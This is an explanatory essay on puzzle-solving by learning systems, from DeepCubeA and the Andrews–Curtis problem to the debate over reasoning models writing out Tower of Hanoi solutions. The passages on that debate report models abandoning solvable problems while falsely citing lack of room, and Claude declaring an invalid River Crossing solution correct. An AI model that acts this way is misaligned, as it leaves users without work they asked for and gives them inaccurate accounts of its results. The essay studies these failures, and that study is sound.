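Every game of Go or Nim produces a result, however badly the players play. A Rubik's Cube has 4.3 × 10^19 positions and only one of them is solved, so a program that turns the faces at random will practically never get a reward. McAleer, Agostinelli and colleagues point out this difference from two-player games in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Approximate Policy Iteration*. A tall Tower of Hanoi poses the same problem. Yet in 2019 a learning system called DeepCubeA solved the cube without any human solutions, by learning from the solved position outwards. The same approach works on sliding-tile puzzles but fails on the Andrews–Curtis problem, an open question in algebra that also takes the form of a one-player puzzle.

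### Learning backwards from the solved cube

Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's cube with deep reinforcement learning and search*, describe DeepCubeA as a value network combined with a search. The network takes the colours of the cube's 54 stickers and returns one number, an estimate J of how many quarter turns remain. There is no policy network. Training repeats four steps:

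1. Take a solved cube and make between 1 and 30 random turns.
2. Try each of the 12 possible turns from the resulting position, and compute the network's estimate for each outcome.
3. Take the lowest of these estimates and add one, for the turn it took to get there.
4. Adjust the network so that its estimate for the original position moves towards this number.

As a formula, the target for a position s is

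target(s) = 1 + min over a of J(s after turn a), with J(solved) = 0

The only outside information is the zero assigned to the solved cube. If a table had an entry for every position, all starting at zero, one round of updates would give every unsolved position the value 1. After two rounds, positions one turn from the goal would still have 1, and all other unsolved positions would have 2. After t rounds, the correct distances would have spread to every position within t turns of the goal. No cube is more than 26 quarter turns from solved, so 26 rounds would complete the table.

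DeepCubeA can't store such a table, so its network has to generalise. In 36 hours it trained on 10 billion positions, at most one in four billion of those that exist. Like the imaginary table, it became accurate first near the goal and then further out. Working backwards from a goal is an old idea, which Agostinelli and colleagues trace to means–ends analysis, the technique behind the General Problem Solver.

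The estimates are imperfect, so DeepCubeA uses them to guide a weighted A* search. This search keeps a list of positions that it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each one a score:

f = λg + h

Here g is the number of turns made so far, h is the network's estimate of the turns remaining, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The search explores the positions with the lowest scores first. Suppose one position is 8 turns from the start with an estimated 12 to go, and another is 3 turns from the start with an estimated 14.5 to go. With λ = 0, only the estimate counts, so the search explores the first position before the second. With λ = 0.6, the scores are 16.8 and 16.3, so the search goes back to the second, which may lead to a shorter solution. DeepCubeA used λ = 0.6 for the cube and explored 10,000 positions at a time. On a set of 100 cubes that Agostinelli and colleagues used to choose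 these settings, the average solution took 21.4 turns, compared with 59 when λ was 0 and the search explored one position at a time.

The test set contained 1,000 cubes, each scrambled with at least 1,000 random turns. DeepCubeA solved all of them, and 60.3 per cent of its solutions were the shortest possible. Another 36.4 per cent were two turns too long and the rest were four too long. (An excess of one or three can't occur, because every quarter turn switches the arrangement of the corners between odd and even.)

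A solver built by experts did better on these cubes, always finding the shortest solution and taking 2.2 seconds on average against DeepCubeA's 24, but it relied on group theory and 182 gigabytes of lookup tables. On three cubes at the maximum distance of 26 turns from the solved state, both solvers found shortest solutions, but the expert solver took almost four hours on average and DeepCubeA took 19 seconds.

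### Tiles, lights and boxes

Agostinelli and colleagues also trained networks for other puzzles. In the 15-puzzle, a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a 4×4 frame with one empty square until they are in order. The 24-, 35- and 48-puzzles are larger versions. DeepCubeA solved every test position of every puzzle in the table.

| Puzzle | Positions | Average solution, in moves | Shortest solutions |
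|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 4.3 × 10^19 | 21.5 | 60.3% |
| 15-puzzle | 1.0 × 10^13 | 52.0 | 99.4% |
| 24-puzzle | 7.7 × 10^24 | 89.5 | 97.0% |
| 35-puzzle | 1.8 × 10^41 | About 125 | Too hard to check |
| 48-puzzle | 3.0 × 10^62 | About 253 | Too hard to check |
| Lights Out, 7×7 | 5.6 × 10^14 | 24.3 | 100% |

The high figure for the 15-puzzle is for random boards. DeepCubeA found the shortest solution for only three of the 17 boards furthest from the goal, which take 80 moves to solve.

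The result on Lights Out is surprising, given how badly networks did at Nim. Pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, and the goal is to turn them all off. Pressing a light twice does nothing, so all that matters is which lights to press. On the 7×7 board, whether to press a given light depends on whether the number of lights that are on in some fixed set is odd or even, which is a parity question. The training positions probably helped. A board that is one press from solved shows a single small cross of lights, and the network can learn such boards before boards that look random, much as an LSTM could learn parity when some of its strings were short.

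Scrambling backwards must also produce positions that can be solved. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. Agostinelli and colleagues therefore started from finished boards and pulled the boxes away. DeepCubeA then solved all 1,000 test boards.

### More search, simpler training

*Beyond Single-Step Updates* (2025) describes DeepCubeA as the first learning system to solve these puzzles reliably without human guidance. Its predecessor, DeepCube, used a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's and took a median of ten minutes to solve a cube, according to *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018).

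Later systems kept the backward scrambling and simplified the rest. Takano (2021), in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, trained a network, EfficientCube, to guess the last turn of a random scramble, so that the solver could undo it. Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, had a network guess how many random turns had produced a position. This number is usually larger than the true distance, because random turns often undo each other, but the search only needs to know which positions are closer. Their solver uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising positions at each step and discards the others. On DeepCubeA's test cubes, the results were:

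| Solver | Positions kept per step | Average solution | Shortest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCubeA | Different search | 21.50 | 60.3% |
| EfficientCube | 262,144 | 21.26 | 69.6% |
| Chervov and colleagues, one network | 262,144 | 21.14 | 75.4% |
| Chervov and colleagues, one network | 16.8 million | 20.69 | 97.3% |
| Chervov and colleagues, best of 26 networks | 16.8 million | 20.67 | 98.4% |

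Beyond a certain point, more training data hardly improved the solutions, but a wider beam kept helping. With the widest beam, a single-layer network with 340,000 weights, about a fortieth as many as DeepCubeA has, found the shortest solution 90.4 per cent of the time. So a rough estimate of the distance to the solved state is enough for the cube if the search is large.

Chervov and colleagues also solved 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes, which no learned solver had done before. Their solutions were shorter than the best from a 2023 contest with more than a thousand teams. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) has since reported a faster solver, which takes an average of 50.7 seconds for a 4×4×4 cube, compared with 330.6 seconds for the solver of Chervov and colleagues.

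### A language model that fails on the easiest boards

All of these solvers search. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch to solve the 15-puzzle without search, by imitating solutions. The model's vocabulary had 17 symbols: the 15 tiles, the empty square, and a full stop to mark the end. Each training text listed the 16 squares of a starting board and then the tile that moved at each step. An ordinary program, the "teacher", supplied solutions to a million random boards.

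The model solved 99.9 per cent of new random boards. In a test on 3,000 of them, it played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996, found a different solution on two and failed on two. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion boards. In one of Bhatia's examples it took 88 moves, though no board needs more than 80, so the method it learned is reliable but doesn't always find the shortest solution.

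Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from solved. The model made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It assigned its first mistakes probabilities above 97 per cent.

This is because the training boards were random, and only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the goal. A million of them would probably include none. Every training solution passes through a board one move from solved, but the text never lists that board. It lists only the starting board and the moves, so the model learns to finish a solution it has begun. That ability didn't transfer to the same position written out as a starting board.

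DeepCubeA's training was very different in this respect. Its network receives the current position each time, and for the 15-puzzle it was trained on scrambles of 1 to 500 moves, so at least 4 per cent of its training boards were within 20 moves of the goal. Agostinelli and colleagues saw a milder form of Bhatia's result on the cube. A network they trained to copy the expert solver's exact distances became more accurate than DeepCubeA on cubes with 20 or more scrambling turns. But on lightly scrambled cubes, a simple search did worse with this network. They suspect that the network overestimated short distances.

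### The Andrews–Curtis problem

In algebra, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, like the turns of a Rubik's Cube. One way to describe a group is to name a few basic operations, say x and y, and list some sequences of them that amount to doing nothing. These sequences are called relators, and the whole description is called a presentation. The operation that undoes x is written x⁻¹.

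The smallest group contains only the operation of doing nothing. Its simplest presentation with two basic operations has the relators x and y, which says directly that each of them does nothing. Other pairs of relators describe the same group in a more roundabout way, and the puzzle is to simplify such a pair to x and y with three kinds of move:

- Invert a relator, by reversing its order and undoing each letter.
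- Attach one relator to the end of the other.
- Put a letter in front of a relator and its inverse at the end.

A letter and its inverse cancel when they are next to each other. For example, the relators xyy and xyyy can be reduced to y and x, which solves the puzzle. Inverting the first gives y⁻¹y⁻¹x⁻¹, and attaching the second to its end leaves y after cancellation. Inverting this y and attaching the result three times to the end of xyyy leaves x. Inverting y⁻¹ again then restores y.

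James Andrews and Morton Curtis conjectured in 1965 that the moves always suffice, as long as there are as many relators as basic operations. The conjecture was still open in June 2026. The shortest two-letter presentation that might refute it has the relations xxx = yyyy and xyx = yxy, which come to 13 letters when written as relators. Nobody had simplified it or proved that it can't be simplified.

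A solver may have to make the relators longer before they can get shorter, and nothing limits how long. Martin Bridson and Boris Lishak found solvable presentations that need roughly at least Δ(⌊log₂ k⌋) moves, where k is the total number of letters in the relators, Δ(0) = 2 and Δ(j) = 2^Δ(j−1). The formula gives 65,536 for 13 letters and a number with almost 20,000 digits for 16 letters. The 13-letter presentation above is not one of theirs, but their result means that decades of failed searches are weak evidence that it has no solution.

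### What reinforcement learning and plain search solved

Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2025), in *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, used the Andrews–Curtis problem to study rare, distant rewards. Their test set had 1,190 presentations from a family that Charles Miller and Paul Schupp had proposed as possible counterexamples. They ran two plain searches on it. The breadth-first search tried everything one move away, then two moves away, and so on, while the greedy search always continued from the shortest presentation found so far.

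Shehper and colleagues trained a program with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the policy in small steps. The program received 1,000 points for a solution and lost up to 10 points per move, though it lost fewer once the relators were very short.

| Method | Limit | Solved, out of 1,190 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 1 million positions | 278 |
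| Greedy search | 1 million positions | 533 |
| PPO | 200 moves per attempt | 431 |
| PPO | 400 moves per attempt | 402 |
| PPO, training unfinished | 2,000 moves per attempt | 219 |

Greedy search, which follows the crude rule of preferring shorter relators, beat the policy trained with PPO. With 200 or 400 moves per attempt, PPO solved nothing that greedy search hadn't also solved, though it often found shorter solutions. AlphaZero's method did worse than PPO. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the learning methods, because the networks were small and the computing power modest.

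Longer attempts can reach more solutions, but they also make it harder to tell which moves contributed to a success. Shehper and colleagues therefore began training with a limit of 200 moves per attempt and raised it in stages to 1,200. The resulting program solved two presentations that greedy search had failed to solve. Its solutions took 205 and 1,085 moves, or 195 and 381 after the researchers removed moves that achieved nothing. In both cases the relators grew by more than ten letters along the way, whereas no solution from greedy search had needed them to grow by more than five.

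One of these two presentations differs by a single letter from a presentation equivalent to the unsolved 13-letter case. As in Nim, similar positions can have very different prospects.

### Measuring how hard a presentation is

Shehper and colleagues measured hardness in several ways. The simplest was the length of the solution a program found. Another was how far the total length has to rise above its starting value, even on the best route to the goal.

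They applied this to the whole puzzle by taking all presentations up to a given length and grouping those that moves could connect without exceeding that length. As the permitted length increases, separate groups merge. If a group first appears at length 13 and joins an older one at length 15, its hardness is 2. Among 64.6 million presentations that can be solved without exceeding length 16, they counted 1,034 groups with hardness 1, 88 with hardness 2 and 20 with hardness 3. The Andrews–Curtis conjecture is equivalent to saying that every group eventually merges with the one that contains the solution.

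A program can't use this measure to choose its next move, because computing it requires the routes that the program is looking for. The researchers tested whether a presentation's immediate surroundings can predict its difficulty instead. They counted the other presentations within five moves, analysed how these connect, and trained a classifier to predict which presentations PPO would solve. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.885 using length alone and 0.962 using the best combination of features. The classifier can apparently recognise hard presentations quite well, but it doesn't find the moves that solve them.

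### Larger moves, and why scrambling fails

Shehper and colleagues also added "supermoves", sequences of basic moves that the program could play as a single move. They chose sequences that occurred in earlier solutions, and the improvement was modest. In *The Two-Hump Problem*, Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026) achieved a much larger improvement with a supermove based on the mathematics. It inserts one relator into the other where at least one pair of letters cancels. With this move, greedy search needed at most 614 positions for every presentation that had previously taken up to a million. It solved 640 of the 1,190 presentations, over a hundred more than before.

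Combining moves into larger ones gives a search more choices at each step, but this need not slow it much. *A\* Search Without Expansions* (Agostinelli, Shmakov and McAleer, 2021) describes a search that uses a network to score all the available moves at once. On the Rubik's Cube, adding 1,872 combined moves to the usual 12 made this search less than four times slower.

Of the 640 presentations that Fagan and colleagues solved, 604 were solved by searching fewer than 10,000 positions. Raising the limit to a million positions solved another 36, and raising it to ten million solved no more. Almost every presentation was either easy or out of reach, so a learner had few cases of medium difficulty to learn from.

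DeepCubeA's method of scrambling the solved state doesn't fill this gap for the Andrews–Curtis problem. Random moves from the solved presentation mostly make the relators longer in ways that greedy shortening can reverse. Scrambling the unsolved 13-letter presentation is no better, since the programs reduce the result to the same 13 letters. Scrambling works on the cube because all of its finitely many positions are within 26 turns of the goal, and scrambles of up to 30 turns provide examples at every distance. The Andrews–Curtis puzzle has infinitely many positions, and random moves seldom find the ones that are hard but solvable.

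Fagan and colleagues made such cases by substitution, for instance by replacing every x in a solvable presentation with xy. The old solution translates into a solution of the new presentation, with a few extra moves at the end, but the relators may have to become much longer along the way. With this and related techniques, they built a collection of more than 1.1 million hard presentations with known solutions. Training on such data improved their PPO programs.

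### Distant goals and growing puzzles

A Tower of Hanoi with 41 discs has about as many positions as a Rubik's Cube, but it can be 2.2 trillion moves from solved, while the cube is never more than 26 turns away. This difference matters when training positions are generated by scrambling backwards from the solved state. Thirty turns are enough to reach any position of the cube, but thirty moves from a finished tower can't shift any disc larger than the fifth smallest. Random scrambling would take far too long to produce the training positions that a value network for the tower would need.

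DeepCubeA was also never tested on a puzzle larger than those it trained on. Its network for the 15-puzzle has 256 inputs, one for each combination of tile and square, so it can't take a 24-puzzle as input. Each of the four sizes of sliding puzzle had its own separately trained network, as did the larger cubes. The results are evidence that the training method works at several sizes, but they don't test length generalisation. A person who solves the 15-puzzle row by row can use the same method on a frame of any size, though the solution will be far from the shortest. AlphaNPI generalised in this way on the Tower of Hanoi, but its designers had supplied the recursive structure.

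In the Andrews–Curtis work, people made the step from solved examples to a general procedure. Greedy search solved all 170 test cases in the simplest branch of the Miller–Schupp family, which prompted Shehper and colleagues to look for a proof that covered the whole branch. In that branch, the first relator makes yx equal to xyy, so an x can move left past a y if the y becomes yy. The procedure uses this and similar rules to collect every x on the left of the second relator and every x⁻¹ on the right, until the relator reduces to x equals some power of y, after which the remaining steps are easy. This works for a second relator of any length, but each x can double the number of y's it passes, so the intermediate words can grow exponentially, as the list of moves does in the Tower of Hanoi.

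## Reasoning models writing out Tower of Hanoi solutions

The learning systems described so far had to work out a puzzle from rewards or examples. A large language model has usually been trained on the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi already, because it is a standard programming exercise. Asking such a model to write out every move tests whether it can carry out a known method for hundreds of steps without a mistake. In June 2025, a team at Apple reported that leading models could do this for small towers but failed completely on slightly taller ones. Critics replied that the test was at fault, and the team responded in a revised version of the paper that November.

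### Four puzzles and a sudden drop

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with this "thinking" switched on and off, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its standard model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model faced four puzzles of increasing size:

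- Tower of Hanoi, with up to 12 discs in the revised version.
- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between them. The colours have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents cross a river in a boat for two or three. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
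- Blocks World, in which stacks of lettered blocks have to match a target arrangement.

The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator then played through the listed moves. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made it fail.

| Discs | Shortest solution | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 moves | Claude with thinking was right nearly every time |
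| 7 | 127 moves | Reasoning models began to fail |
| 8 | 255 moves | R1 solved 18.2%; first errors typically came around move 40 or 50 |
| 9 | 511 moves | R1 collapsed |
| 10 | 1,023 moves | First errors typically came around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 moves | Claude's first error came before move 50 |

The last two rows are odd. The shortest solution for twelve discs begins by moving the top ten to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the solution for ten discs. If a model gets 100 moves right with ten discs but fails before move 50 with twelve, the moves themselves can't be the reason.

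On all four puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest instances and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized instances, and both kinds failed on large ones. The reasoning models wrote longer thoughts as the puzzles grew, but close to the point of collapse their thoughts became shorter, even though they had most of their token allowance left. This shortening was clearest in o3-mini and milder in Claude.

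Shojaee and colleagues also checked the draft solutions in Claude's reasoning. With up to four discs, Claude often found a correct solution early, then tried wrong ones. With five to seven discs, later drafts were slightly better than earlier ones. With eight or more, hardly any drafts were correct.

### Following a supplied algorithm

The researchers then put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same number of discs. This surprised the researchers, because finding a solution should take much more computation than following one.

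The result is less surprising if the models already knew the algorithm, as some critics pointed out. The revised paper therefore includes the same test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, where providing pseudocode again made no real difference. But the Checker Jumping pseudocode is a backtracking search that tries possible moves without specifying the right one, so a model that followed it would still have to do most of the work of finding a solution. The recursive Hanoi algorithm does determine every move, but the rule of alternating between moving disc 1 and making the only legal move with another disc would have been a purer test of execution, because it needs almost no memory.

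In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 for only the first c moves of a ten-disc solution, and shuffled the disc labels so that a memorised answer would be wrong. The prompt explained how to work out which disc to move by writing the move number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased. Since the number of discs and the rule stayed the same, the length of the list alone was enough to cause the failure.

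They explain this with small errors in the network's attention mechanism, the part that picks out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. The errors build up with the length of the text, and the network writes a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold. Under some simplifying assumptions, the accuracy a over c moves is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, γ is its incomplete version, r is a noise rate and q is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. If q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With an invented noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy would be 98 per cent for 50 moves, 63 per cent for 100, 22 per cent for 200 and 6 per cent for 400. A steady build-up of noise can therefore look like a sudden collapse.

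The formula fitted the results on Hanoi and most of the other tasks, but this is only modest evidence for the mechanism, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves. The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all until the researchers made the model follow one fixed method.

Random sampling was another suggested cause of the collapse. A language model assigns a probability to every next token and normally draws one at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to draw a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment on R1 after setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, so that the model always wrote its most probable token. R1 then failed at eight discs, one disc earlier than with sampling. They conclude that sampling didn't cause the collapse and slightly delayed it.

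The first conclusion seems right, but the second is weakly supported. Without randomness, the same prompt gives practically the same answer every time, so each tower height is effectively a single trial. A model that solves eight discs in 18 per cent of its sampled attempts would probably fail a single trial anyway. The experiment also does not count against Raju and Netrapalli's explanation, in which the errors arise inside the network and can make a wrong token the most probable one.

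### Did the models run out of room?

The best-known reply to the Apple study, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. It argued that the models had stopped because their answers were getting too long, and quoted as evidence a model that broke off a Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". Alex Lawsen ran the experiments and credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

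Lawsen's first version assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step of its reasoning, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at seven or eight discs. Readers objected that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the estimate. At about ten tokens per move, an eight-disc solution takes about 2,600 tokens and a twelve-disc solution about 41,000, so both fit within the limit. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before any real limit, and argues instead that the models misjudge how many tokens they can use.

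Shojaee and colleagues reply that the errors come too early for length to be the cause. With eight discs, the first error typically comes about 15 per cent of the way through the solution. This rules out a hard limit on output length as the cause, but not Lawsen's revised explanation, since a model that predicts its solution won't fit might become less careful long before it reaches the limit.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested that explanation directly. They gave six reasoning models 30 problems at each tower height, up to twelve discs, all within the models' output limits. A panel of language models then read the reasoning and sorted the failures into those where a reasoning model gave up, citing a lack of room, and those where it tried and got the answer wrong.

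| Model | Failures in which it gave up, citing lack of room |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The top two are the main reasoning models in the Apple study, and on the tallest towers they gave up nearly every time. This probably explains part of the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues saw, and perhaps also why the models' reasoning became shorter near that point. It can't explain all of the collapse, because the other four models mostly failed while attempting a solution.

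When the researchers asked the models afterwards how many tokens a solution had needed, the estimates were about 24 per cent too high if the model had complained about lack of room, and 19 per cent too low otherwise. For the same model at the same tower height, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained such complaints. The complaints didn't necessarily cause the errors, since a model may be more likely to complain once its attempt is already going badly.

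In a more informative experiment, they trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct reasoning that contained no complaints about room. They used even numbers of discs for training and odd numbers for testing. With seven discs, the rate of complaints fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent, or from one problem out of 30 to two. With five discs, accuracy rose from 76.7 to 83.3 per cent. After training, this model, at least, gave up much less often but still failed nearly all the seven-disc problems.

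### A tool that keeps track of the discs

A model that writes out a list of moves also has to keep track of where every disc is. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed that need by having models move one disc at a time with a tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Each model also had the full history of its moves.

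The tool didn't prevent the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed with fewer discs when using it than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They tended to return to earlier positions and repeat the same moves from there. Because every move in the puzzle is reversible, a solver that keeps making the same bad choices can loop for ever. As the tower grew, the models' choices became less like both the best moves and random ones, so they weren't simply guessing.

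Losing track of the discs therefore can't have been these models' only problem. The evidence is thin, though. Su and colleagues ran each test once, with at most eight discs. They gave the tool only to two standard models and tested the reasoning versions without it, so the experiment doesn't show how the tool would have affected the models at the centre of the Apple study.

A later experiment suggests that the history of moves may itself reduce accuracy. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave reasoning models the best strategy and made a fresh call for every move, showing the model only the current position. This generally worked better than having the model write many moves in one response. For o4-mini, the chance of an error was at most 8 per cent on any step of the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve discs. That is still far too high for thousands of moves unless something, such as a vote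 among several answers, corrects the mistakes. This experiment and the earlier one used different models and gave them different help, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the history.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked the models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the moves for 15 discs, instead of listing the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. The full list has 32,767 moves and would take around 330,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact success rate and says there were too few trials for a firm statistical result. Still, the finding is easy to believe, because the program is only a few lines long and appears in many textbooks.

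For that reason, Shojaee and colleagues don't accept it as evidence of reasoning. They compare it to a student using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method. They add that a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps may also struggle to write complex code or coordinate several tools.

The two sides hardly disagree about what the models can do. Both accept that the models know the algorithm, and Apple's own test with the algorithm in the prompt suggests that knowing it isn't the obstacle. The models fail at executing it. Lawsen argues that a correct program shows the reasoning is intact, whereas Shojaee and colleagues consider carrying out the steps part of reasoning.

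Lawsen's test is more relevant in practice, since anybody who needed the list of moves would run a program. But a model could pass it by remembering the recursion rather than working it out. Asking for a program that solves an unfamiliar puzzle would be a better test, and Shojaee and colleagues say that tools become valuable when the algorithm isn't already known.

### The eleven-move puzzle

In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write about 100 correct moves of the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, but it failed at River Crossing with three actors and three agents, which takes only eleven crossings. It typically made its first error at the fourth crossing. There are at most 128 ways to place the six people and the boat on the two banks, and the safety rule forbids many of them, so a simple search program would solve the puzzle instantly.

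Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing problems with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, but the Apple team had scored the models' answers to them as failures. In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases, explaining that six pairs need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. That explanation understates the flaw in the original test. They are correct, however, that the main finding doesn't depend on those cases, because the models were already failing at three pairs.

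In an example in the appendix with only two pairs, Claude judged three safe positions unsafe. It then accepted a position in which one actor was with the other actor's agent, and said the solution was correct. The solution was only five crossings long, so the failure was in checking the rule and had little to do with length.

Lawsen concludes that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The comment compares the Tower of Hanoi, where each move is trivial to choose, with Blocks World, where finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. It wrongly lists the Tower of Hanoi's branching factor as 1. Su and colleagues note that every position has two or three legal moves, and even a player who never moves the same disc twice in a row has two choices whenever disc 1 moves. Lawsen may have meant that the known rule leaves only one move to consider,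 but the figure for Blocks World counts legal moves, so the two aren't comparable. The mistake doesn't undermine the larger point, because a solver who knows the rule never has to search.

Shojaee and colleagues agree in part. Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as solutions got longer, but length predicted little about accuracy from one puzzle to another. The models solved Hanoi puzzles requiring around 100 moves more than half the time, but consistently failed on River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles requiring around ten or twenty. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this to large River Crossing problems being rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. Lawsen attributes it to the individual decisions being harder. Both explanations could be true, and neither side ran an experiment to separate them.

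Pushkin and Abbé provide better evidence that the steps differ in difficulty, because they gave their models the best strategy for both puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, the errors were spread fairly evenly. On Checker Jumping, the models made almost no errors on most steps but were wrong more than half the time on a few. This happened to GPT-5.2 with 15 checkers of each colour, a puzzle that takes 255 moves, the same number as the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi. One such step can stop a model even if it is reliable on all the others, and asking again doesn't help if it keeps giving the same wrong answer.

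The hard steps mostly differed from model to model. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from what each model has learned than from the puzzle itself, which fits Apple's explanation better than it fits a general ranking of puzzles by difficulty.

### Newer models

The models in the original study date from early 2025 or before. In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues reported a broader test in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They used nine kinds of puzzle: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing, Rubik's Cube, Sudoku, water jugs, graph colouring, logical satisfiability, and sums in which letters stand for digits. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus and, from the earlier generation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each puzzle had at least five difficulty levels, and a program checked every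 answer.

A model's limit on one puzzle is a poor guide to its limit on another. All six models solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, and the weaker ones began to fail at the third. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed there, although it had the best overall record, with about 80 per cent of its answers correct across all the puzzles. On River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable at levels where the other models, including DeepSeek V3.2, often failed. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the sixth level of Rubik's Cube.

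Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with a genuine algorithm would get worse gradually, whereas one that relies on familiar patterns would fail abruptly. That test works poorly on the Tower of Hanoi because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. Even a program that followed the right algorithm with a small, constant chance of error per move would go from mostly right to almost always wrong within a few discs.

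River Crossing no longer looks like a general weakness of reasoning models, since two of the newer ones handled it well. The limit on complete Hanoi solutions is less clear. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got further than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but both were released in 2025. There appears to be no comparable test of models released in 2026, so it is unknown how many discs they could manage in one written answer.

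## Tower of Hanoi in a million steps

In November 2025, five months after the Apple study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. GPT-4.1 mini is a small language model, not a reasoning model. It wrote one move per answer, and a move counted only after it had appeared in several separate answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues call this system MAKER in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They gave the model the method for solving the puzzle, so the experiment tested only whether it could follow a method for a very long time.

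### How small errors add up

If a system gets each step right with probability p, and nothing corrects its mistakes, it gets s steps right in a row with probability p^s. This makes long solutions very sensitive to the per-step error rate:

| Per-step error rate | Chance of solving 10 discs (1,023 moves) | Chance of solving 20 discs (1,048,575 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.003% | Practically zero |
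| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 35% |

For even odds on 20 discs, the error rate has to be about 7 in 10 million.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H that a system can complete with a chosen probability t:

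H = ln t / ln p

For even odds, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, which gives 69 steps at an error rate of 1 per cent and 693 at 0.1 per cent. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore makes the longest manageable task ten times as long, although a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is for this reason. Counting discs has the same effect, because adding about three discs makes a Hanoi solution ten times as long.

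### Whether the error rate stays constant

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Raju and Netrapalli found that this assumption fitted their data badly, and an experiment by Sinha and colleagues suggests one reason. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

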